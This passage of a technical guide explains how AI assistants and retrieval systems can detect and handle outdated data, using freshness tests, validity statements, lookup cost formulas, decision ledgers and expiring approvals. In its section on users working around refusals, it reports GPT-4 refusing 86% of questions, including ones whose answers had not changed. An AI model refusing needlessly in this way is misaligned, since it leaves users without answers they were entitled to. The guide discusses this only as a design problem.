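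The newest document isn't always the right one, even when every document is dated correctly. *When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (2026) explains that a new law generally doesn't apply to events before it took effect, though there are exceptions. A court hearing a dispute today may therefore have to apply an earlier version of the law, which a rule favoring recent documents would rank lower.

A designer can check how strongly a language model favours new documents when it ranks them. *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* (2025) describes a method in which the model ranks 100 passages, then ranks them again after the designer adds invented publication dates that make the lowest-ranked passage the newest. The text of the passages stays the same, so any large change in rank comes from the dates.

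### Writing a validity statement

The shop from earlier, which shortened its returns period from 30 days to 14, shows what a validity statement adds. Suppose the change applies to purchases from 1 June 2026, but the assistant retrieves only the old policy. A prompt with a bare date might read:

> Returns policy, March 2024: Customers may return items within 30 days.
>
> Today's date: 12 June 2026.
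>
> Question: I bought a coat on 5 June. How long do I have to return it?

Nothing here tells the model that the policy has changed, so it will probably answer 30 days. With a validity statement, the prompt would read:

> Returns policy, March 2024: Customers may return items within 30 days. This policy applies only to purchases made before 1 June 2026.
>
> Today's date: 12 June 2026.
>
> Question: I bought a coat on 5 June. How long do I have to return it?

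The second prompt ties the policy to the date of purchase. A customer who bought a coat on 28 May still has 30 days, even if they ask after the change. Saying that the policy "expired on 1 June" would suggest the wrong answer for that customer.

The second prompt rules out 30 days for the coat bought on 5 June, but it doesn't give the new period. If the system has the new policy, the prompt should include it too. Otherwise, the prompt should instruct the model to report that it doesn't have the new period instead of guessing.

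The database can supply the end date if it stores validity intervals and closes them when a replacement arrives. A blank end date may mean that the rule still holds or that nobody has recorded the change, so "last confirmed on 4 May, no end date recorded" is more accurate than "currently valid". The studies here didn't test that wording, so a designer should try it on questions with known answers before using it.

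#### Finding the end date in a document

Sometimes the only sign that a document no longer applies is a statement in a newer one, and a designer might ask a language model to find such statements. *Do LLMs Truly "Understand" When a Precedent Is Overruled?* (Zhang, Savelka and Ashley, 2025) tested this on 236 pairs of US Supreme Court cases in which the later decision explicitly overruled the earlier one. The models received the full text of the later decision, typically about 17,600 words. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly named every overruled case for 73% of the pairs, and GPT-5 did so for 71%. When given the names of both cases and asked whether one had overruled the other, GPT-5 wrongly answered no for 55 of the 236 pairs.

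These are 2025 models, and newer ones may do better, but a system that missed a quarter of such statements would leave many outdated rules marked as valid. A designer could use the model's findings as suggestions for a person to confirm. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) calls the automatic detection of overturned case law an unsolved research problem, and cites an estimate that higher courts reverse about 7.8% of lower-court decisions. The designers of its retrieval system chose to rely on internal documents that include alerts about overturned cases, rather than search all case law.

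#### Changes to part of a document

A new guideline may change who should receive a drug without changing the dose. Marking the whole old guideline as expired would then discard advice that still holds, so it is better to attach a validity statement to each recommendation.

Models also struggle to apply such changes fully. In *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models an old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline for each of 1,709 changes. The strongest model, GPT-5.6 Sol, reflected the general direction of the change in 98.0% of its answers but included every important part of it in only 77.9%. An incomplete answer isn't always harmful. In a sample of 300 answers that two doctors reviewed, 144 were incomplete, and 61 of those were clinically wrong.

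A stronger instruction to prefer the updated evidence helped only a little. For Qwen3-4B, the share of answers that kept outdated advice fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, but the share of complete answers hardly changed. If a rule has several conditions, the prompt should state which ones changed.

### Removing blanket instructions to trust the document

Many RAG prompts tell the model to answer from the supplied documents even when they contradict what it learned in training. That is sensible if the documents are reliably newer than the model. If some documents may be outdated, the tests by Ahmed and colleagues suggest removing the instruction, along with any label such as "most current" that the system hasn't verified.

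Without the instruction, a system might lose some corrections. The researchers tested current documents only with the instruction in place, so their results don't show how many it would lose. A designer could try a conditional version, such as "use this policy if it applies on the date of purchase", and compare it with the original instruction and with no instruction on a mix of current and outdated documents.

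### Treating disagreement as a reason to check

A system can ask the model each question twice, once without the document and once with it. If the answers differ, at least one of them is wrong or incomplete, and the system has a reason to check before acting. This comparison would catch every overturned answer in the study, because an answer counts as overturned only if it was right without the document and wrong with it.

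Useful corrections look the same as errors caused by outdated documents. Suppose 100 of 1,000 documents are outdated and the questions resemble the medical ones in the study. At the rates Qwen-7B showed when told to follow the document, outdated documents would change about 45 right answers, while current documents would correct about 360 wrong ones. Only 11% of the disagreements would involve an outdated document, barely more than the 10% found by checking documents at random.

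Under the same assumptions, outdated documents would change about 85 of GPT-5.5's answers and current ones about 40, so about two-thirds of the disagreements would come from outdated documents. The comparison is therefore most useful with a model that knows the subject well, which is also the kind of model whose accuracy old documents can reduce most.

Agreement between the model and a document is less informative, because both may be out of date. A model trained before Nicolás Maduro's capture and a news article from 2025 would both name him as Venezuela's president. For private facts, such as the port in the company's note, the model has no knowledge of its own to compare with the document.

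## Choosing what to do when data may be stale

Refreshing data, lowering confidence with age and adding validity statements all make stale answers rarer, but some will remain. For each question, the system has to choose between giving its stored answer, checking the source and doing something else. It can base that choice on a freshness test, which estimates whether the reference data is still correct, and a confidence test, which compares the answer's score with the threshold.

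### Why one combined score hides old data

The chance that an answer is still right is its confidence score multiplied by the estimated chance that the data is still current. Averaging the two numbers instead lets high confidence make up for old data, even though an answer read correctly from outdated data is still wrong. For example, an answer with a confidence of 0.98 and a 0.64 chance of being current has about a 0.63 chance of being right, but the average is 0.81, so it passes a threshold of 0.8.

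The product is a better estimate than the average, but it doesn't show why a result is low. A confidence of 0.95 with a 0.70 chance of being current gives 0.665, and so does a confidence of 0.70 with a 0.95 chance. A lookup would probably help the first answer but would do little for the second, because there the data is probably current and the model is unsure how to interpret it.

Designers still have to set the two limits together. If both are 0.90, an answer can pass with only a 0.81 chance of being right. Setting both to 0.95 keeps that chance above 0.90.

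The freshness test should come before the confidence test, because new data can change both the answer and its score. It has three steps:

1. Fail the data if there is evidence of a change, such as a different content hash (the case in which EA-Graph refuses a query) or an end date that has passed. A contradiction between the document and the model's own answer can also count.
2. Fail the data if nobody knows when the system last checked it.
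3. Otherwise, estimate the chance that the data still holds from its age and type, and compare that with the limit.

The two tests have four possible combinations of results:

| | Confidence passes | Confidence fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Freshness passes** | Answer or act | Look for different evidence, ask the user to clarify, or refer the question to a person |
| **Freshness fails** | Look up the current data and answer again. If that's impossible, give a dated answer and block any action | Look up the current data, then repeat the confidence test. If that's impossible, refuse or refer the question to a person |

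A single confidence threshold would let through everything in the left column, including the answers that fail the freshness test. The freshness test can still pass a recent note that is already wrong, but it limits how long such a mistake lasts.

Few published systems seem to have a separate step like this. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of AI agents with long-term memory, counts 87 works that deal with validating stored records. Most do it only indirectly, by filtering search results.

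### Comparing the fallbacks

| Fallback | Main cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Live lookup | Time, fees and request limits | The source is out of date or offline, or the model doesn't use the new data |
| Answer with an "as of" date | The reader has to decide whether to check | The reader overlooks the date |
| Refusal | The user gets nothing, even if the stored answer was right | Users find a way around it |
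| Referral to a person | Staff time and a longer wait | The person relies on the same old document |
| Answer given, action blocked | The task stops until someone checks | The user acts on the old answer anyway, or the delay does harm |

Only a lookup or a person can find the new answer, and a lookup usually takes much less effort. But the model also has to use what the lookup returns. *STALE* tests this with 400 scenarios where newer evidence makes an agent's memory out of date. Some of its questions wrongly assume the old situation still holds, and others require the agent to adapt its behaviour without a reminder. The best model got 55.2% right. The new evidence in *STALE* could be anywhere in a very long conversation, so a lookup that returns one port number should be easier to use.

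Blocking an action is useful when a person can judge an old answer but software would just act on it. For example, an assistant could tell an engineer that the port was 8000 when it last checked on 4 May, but not be allowed to write that number into a configuration file. Facebook took a milder approach to old news. Users who clicked the share button on an article more than 90 days old saw a warning, but could still share it (The Next Web, *Facebook will warn you about sharing articles older than 3 months*, 2020).

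### When a lookup pays for itself

A lookup is worth its cost if

$$p \times C > L,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the data is stale, $C$ is the cost of a wrong answer and $L$ is the cost of the lookup. Suppose an error costs \$40 and a lookup costs \$0.30. With a 5% chance of staleness, answering without a lookup has an expected cost of 0.05 × \$40 = \$2.00, so the lookup pays. At 0.5%, the expected cost is only \$0.20, and it doesn't. The break-even point is 0.30/40, or 0.75%.

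That percentage can be converted into a maximum data age. For a fact that changes at random $\lambda$ times a day on average, the lookup starts to pay once the data is older than

$$u = -\frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\left(1 - \frac{L}{C}\right).$$

For a record that changes every 100 days on average, this limit is about 18 hours. If an error costs only \$4, the limit rises to almost eight days. The same record can be fresh enough for a casual question and too old for an expensive action, so the freshness limit should depend on how the system will use the answer.

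The basic rule assumes that a lookup always prevents the error. If the system gets the right answer in only 60% of the cases where the data has changed, the lookup saves \$1.20 instead of \$2.00. However, one lookup can serve several answers. At a 0.5% chance of staleness, a lookup doesn't pay for itself if only one answer uses the new copy, but it does if two answers use it, because the saving doubles to \$0.40.

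The same comparison works for other fallbacks. If a referral costs \$6 in staff time, it is not worth using to avoid a 5% chance of a \$40 error, but it is worth using if the error would cost \$400, because the expected loss is then \$20.

### Whether people heed "as of" dates

Including the data's date in an answer takes almost no effort, but it prevents an error only if the reader notices the date and takes it into account. The evidence on whether readers do this is indirect and mostly discouraging.

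Almost every February, a Guardian story from February 2013 about horsemeat in a supermarket's products gets a surge of visits from Facebook. The Guardian's Chris Moran, quoted by Nieman Lab, says that someone finds the story through a search, notices the month but not the year, and shares it. The Guardian responded by making the age of its old stories more prominent, including in links on social media.

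Even professional writers can miss a date in their own text. *Academ-AI* (2024) collects academic papers that appear to contain undisclosed AI writing. Of these, 49.0% refer to the model's knowledge cutoff, with phrases such as "As of my last knowledge update in September 2023". The people who submitted these papers either didn't notice the phrase or didn't think it worth removing. The 49.0% figure doesn't show how often people miss such phrases, because a paper is much harder to identify as AI-written once its writer has deleted them.

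Many aircraft have displays that show weather radar images along with their age. In a safety alert, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB, 2012) warned that the actual weather data could be 15 to 20 minutes older than the displayed age. The alert described two fatal accidents in which pilots had these images available near fast-developing storms. In *Nulled NEXRAD Radar Latency Research*, Dumont, Kessinger and colleagues (2022) say it is a safety risk for pilots to treat such images as real time.

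Knowing about the delay doesn't seem to be enough to keep pilots from misreading radar displays. An Aviation Week article calls it unlikely that any current pilot is unaware of the delay, yet it reports 13 accidents in which investigators mentioned the displays in their analysis. In several, a pilot misinterpreted the image. Without a count of safe flights, the 13 accidents can't show how often pilots make this mistake.

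The radar case also shows that an accurate date can mislead. The display gave the age of the combined image, but pilots needed the age of the weather observations in it. A language model's stated cutoff can mislead in a similar way. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* notes that Claude's instructions gave its cutoff as August 2025, while the documented training cutoff was January 2025. An answer dated from those instructions would look seven months newer than its training data.

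A designer should therefore put each fact's age beside it, counted from the last time the fact was checked against its source. "Port 8000, last checked five months ago" is harder to misread than a date at the bottom of the page. If another language model will read the answer, even a clear date may have little effect, as the tests by Ahmed and colleagues showed. Dated answers make sense where a mistake would do little harm, but the evidence for them is too weak to rely on where an error would be serious.

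### Changes between a decision and its action

A lookup can confirm that data is current when an agent makes a decision, but the agent may not act until hours or days later. *Fresh at Decision, Stale at Action* (Merimi, Bakkali and Sakat, 2026) studies what can go wrong in between. In its main example, an assistant correctly chooses a restaurant at 13:05 for dinner at 20:30. At 18:40, the grid operator announces emergency works at a substation that will cut power to the restaurant's district from 19:50, making the choice wrong.

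They describe each decision with six times:

- $t_w$: someone writes down the evidence.
- $t_v$: the system last verifies it.
- $t_d$: the system decides.
- $t_r$: the last chance to change the decision passes (19:00 in the example).
- $t_a$: the action begins.
- $t_e$: the outcome becomes known.

If a fact changes at a constant average rate $\lambda$, the chance that it still holds when the action begins is

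$$e^{-\lambda(t_d - t_v)} \times e^{-\lambda(t_a - t_d)}.$$

Checking the data at the moment of decision raises the first factor to 1 but doesn't affect the second. The chance therefore can't be higher than $e^{-\lambda\Delta}$, where $\Delta$ is the delay between decision and action.

If a fact changes every 10 days on average and the action comes two days after the decision, the chance that the fact is still unchanged at the time of the action is at most $e^{-0.1 \times 2}$, or 82%. If the data was already three days old at the decision, the chance is only $e^{-0.1 \times 5}$, or 61%. A lookup at the time of the decision would raise it to the 82% limit, but no higher. If the plan depends on three such facts that change independently, the limit falls to 55%.

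The formula assumes that changes come without warning. If the restaurant had already announced it would close that evening, a careful search at 13:05 would have found the problem. To detect unannounced changes, the system needs information that appears after the decision.

Checking again just before acting is the simplest way to get that information, and it should work well for a port number because the live configuration contains the answer. It works less well for the restaurant, because a second search for the restaurant's name would miss the power-cut notice, which mentions only the substation.

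#### Sending news to earlier decisions

Merimi and colleagues' solution is a decision ledger, a record of every open decision with its times, evidence and background facts:

1. When the system makes a decision, a language model writes a few watch conditions, which describe events that would spoil the plan. One might be a power cut at the substation that supplies the restaurant's district.
2. Search software compares each new notice with the open decisions and attaches it to the three that match best.
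3. At the last chance to change a decision, the model reads the attached notices and either keeps the original choice or switches. If there are no notices, the choice stands.

The test used 128 invented decisions, half of which should change. The notice that should change a decision might mention the chosen option, something that option depends on, another name for that dependency, or something further back in the chain of dependencies, such as the substation. Some other notices were traps that mentioned something in a decision's background facts that had no effect on the plan.

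| What the software matches notices against | Decisive notices delivered | Traps delivered, out of 96 | Accuracy, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Accuracy, Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no notices delivered) | 0% | 0 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| Name of the chosen option | 25% | 0 | 62.5% | 52.3% |
| Text of the decision | 62% | 17 | 78.9% | 55.5% |
| Decision text and all background facts | 100% | 89 | 93.0% | 54.7% |
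| Decision text and watch conditions | 92% | 20 | 91.4% | 61.7% |
| No matching (every notice delivered) | 100% | 96 | 91.4% | 56.2% |

The first row is 50% by design, because a system without news keeps every original choice and half of those choices should change. Claude's accuracy depended mostly on whether it received the decisive notice. Ministral gained much less because it often abandoned good plans when it received irrelevant news. Watch conditions helped Ministral most, probably because they delivered almost all the decisive notices with few traps.

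Many of the mistakes were about timing. In one test, the models received only notices related to each decision, and none of the notices justified a change. When the disruption ended before the activity or began after it, Ministral abandoned every plan, while Claude kept them all. As with validity dates, ordinary software can compare these times more reliably than a weak model. In another test, software that dropped notices about disruptions starting too late to affect the plan raised Qwen3-235B's accuracy from 85.3% to 92.0%. With only 75 decisions, the improvement wasn't statistically significant.

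Merimi and colleagues conclude that models act on decisive news once it arrives, but two results in their appendix suggest that this is too strong. When Qwen3-8B received every notice, about 116 per decision, it switched in only 27 of the 60 cases where it should have. Mistral 7B, which they left out of the main comparisons because many of its answers were invalid, switched in only 48.9% of the decisions it answered, even when it received only decisive notices.

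The rule of sending each notice to three decisions could also fail in real use. In the 128-decision test, each decisive notice affected one open decision, but a real power cut could affect hundreds of bookings, and the software would attach the notice to only three. *PACMI* (2026) proposes recording which facts each decision uses, then following those links when new evidence arrives. If a hotel sells out, the system can trace that news to every plan that includes a stay there. This avoids the limit of three, but a missing link would still leave a decision unchanged.

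#### Approvals that expire

The same gap can matter within seconds when one system has to approve another's actions. In *Approved Too Late*, Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026) replayed recorded runs of five simulated systems, including a sensor network and a job dispatcher. Of the approvals that were right at first, between 3.4% and 24.7% had become wrong eight steps later. For a system that acts every quarter of a second, eight steps take two seconds, a plausible delay for a language model.

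They estimate how long an approval will last by dividing the distance to the safety limit by the recent average change per step. For example, the sensor network may lose at most 10% of its data packets. If it is losing 6% and that figure has been changing by 0.4 percentage points a step, the approval lasts about ten steps. If the figure has been changing by 0.8 points a step, the approval lasts about five, so one that takes eight steps to arrive is already too old.

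This rule cut the share of expired approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. In the sensor network, the average performance score stayed at −960 under the rule, whereas giving every approval the same fixed deadline lowered it to −1,200. Shraga and colleagues measured this trade-off in only one of the five systems. The approvals in the tests of the rule also came from a program that applied the safety limit exactly, so the results don't show how well the rule works with a language model's approvals.

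Each approval should therefore record when the system observed the data, when the approval expires and what happens then. The expiry time must be counted from the observation, since a slow model may issue a new approval based on old data. Designers should also choose the response to expiry carefully, because Shraga and colleagues point out that holding back an action isn't inherently safe. A shop's ordering agent that stops whenever its stock figures look old could leave the shelves empty.

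### Backups and reviewers with the same old data

A second source helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistakes. Suppose the port note and a separate network inventory are each out of date 5% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are out of date only 0.25% of the time. If the inventory copies its port numbers from the note, both are out of date 5% of the time. A lookup in the inventory would then cost \$0.30 without reducing the expected \$2.00 loss.

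It is easy to overlook that two sources share data, because they may have different names and belong to different teams, and a "live" lookup may go through a cache. The designer can test for shared data by changing a harmless record at the original source and timing how long each fallback takes to return the new value. If two fallbacks always update at the same time, they probably read the same copy.

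A human reviewer can have the same problem. If the referral contains the question, the assistant's answer and the old note, the reviewer will see that the answer matches the note and approve it. A better referral includes a warning that the data may be out of date, the time the system last checked it and a link to the live configuration. Its question for the reviewer is which port the configuration lists now, instead of whether 8000 looks right. The designer can test whether reviewers check by including some answers known to be stale and counting how many the reviewers catch.

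### When users work around refusals

Suppose an assistant refuses to answer whenever its data is more than a week old. Each day it withholds 300 of its 1,000 answers, of which nine are stale and 291 are still current. Users will soon learn that the refusals are almost always unnecessary, and some will keep their own list of port numbers, which nobody updates. GPT-4 refused 86% of the questions in Zhang and Choi's test, including most of those whose answers hadn't changed, and refusing that often would frustrate users in the same way.

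Evidence of such workarounds is mostly anecdotal. In *Disabling OCSP*, a thread on Mozilla's support forum, an administrator reports switching off a browser security check because it intermittently blocked the organisation's internal websites. An article in Dark Reading describes browser makers' related fear that people would switch to a less strict browser if theirs blocked sites whenever this check failed.

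The system should try a lookup before it refuses and give the user a link to the source if the lookup fails. Designers can also record how often users override a refusal and how often the withheld answer was right. If almost all the withheld answers were right, the freshness limit is probably too strict for that kind of question.

### When the freshness check itself fails

The service that reports whether data is current can go offline. When that happens, a system fails open if it treats the data as fresh and fails closed if it treats the data as stale. Web browsers have dealt with this choice for years.

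A website's security certificate links its name to an encryption key. If someone steals the key, the issuer can revoke the certificate before it expires. Browsers used to check for revocation with a live OCSP query. ImperialViolet's *No, don't enable revocation checking* (2014), a post by the Google Chrome engineer Adam Langley, explains that browsers accepted the certificate if no reply came. Queries could fail for innocent reasons, such as a hotel network blocking them until the guest logged in. If browsers had rejected certificates instead, an attack on one OCSP service could have made many websites unreachable.

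Failing open made the check almost useless against the attackers it was supposed to stop, and ImperialViolet (2012) compares it to "a seat-belt that snaps when you crash". An attacker who can use a stolen key on someone's connection can usually block the OCSP query too.

Even without an attacker, an AI system's freshness service can go down for the same reason that the data changes. The migration that moves a service to port 8080 might also take the configuration server offline for an hour, so the check would fail just when the old port became wrong. Failing open, which means using the data when the check fails, can therefore miss more than the few changes it would miss if outages were random.

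Browsers have since reduced their dependence on live replies. Mozilla's *CRLite* (2025) describes how Firefox downloads a compact list of all revoked certificates found in public logs and updates it every 12 hours. The downloads total about 300 kilobytes a day, and connections no longer wait for a live query, which took a median of 100 milliseconds. However, the list can be up to 12 hours old. A designer could similarly send each assistant a regular list of the records that have changed.

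*CA/Revocation Checking in Firefox* states Mozilla's aim to fail closed "to the greatest extent possible". An AI system can take a middle course between failing closed and failing open by leaving the time of the last successful check unchanged when a check gets no reply, so that the data keeps getting older. A short outage then makes little difference, but a long one eventually makes the data fail the freshness test. Because the age limit is stricter where an error would do more harm, high-stakes actions stop first and casual answers continue for longer.

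#### Deliberate withholding of updates

An attacker may also want a system to keep using old data. ImperialViolet notes that someone could save a signed OCSP reply from before a certificate was revoked and reuse it until it expired, typically a few days later. The reply would still have a genuine signature even though its information was out of date.

The Update Framework, a specification for secure software updates, addresses this with signed statements that expire. An automated process frequently signs a small file that identifies the latest list of available software. A computer looking for updates then does the following:

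1. It records the current time and downloads the signed file.
2. It checks the signature.
3. It rejects the file if its version number is lower than the last one it accepted, which stops an attacker from sending an older file.
4. It checks whether the file had expired at the recorded time. If so, it stops the update and reports a possible freeze attack, the specification's term for holding a system on old data.

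An attacker can still block updates, but can't hide the blocking past the expiry time. The specification leaves the response to the software that uses it, so a designer still has to choose a fallback.

The company in the port example could use the same method. Every hour, its configuration server might sign a statement that gives the current version number and expires after two hours. An assistant with an older version would treat its copy as out of date, and an assistant with no unexpired statement would treat its copy's status as unknown. An attacker who blocked new statements could hide a change for at most two hours. The expiry time also solves the earlier problem with update notices, where a period without changes looked the same as a crashed program.

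A signed statement, like a content hash, can't show whether the source is right, so it wouldn't have helped with the bakery's closing time.
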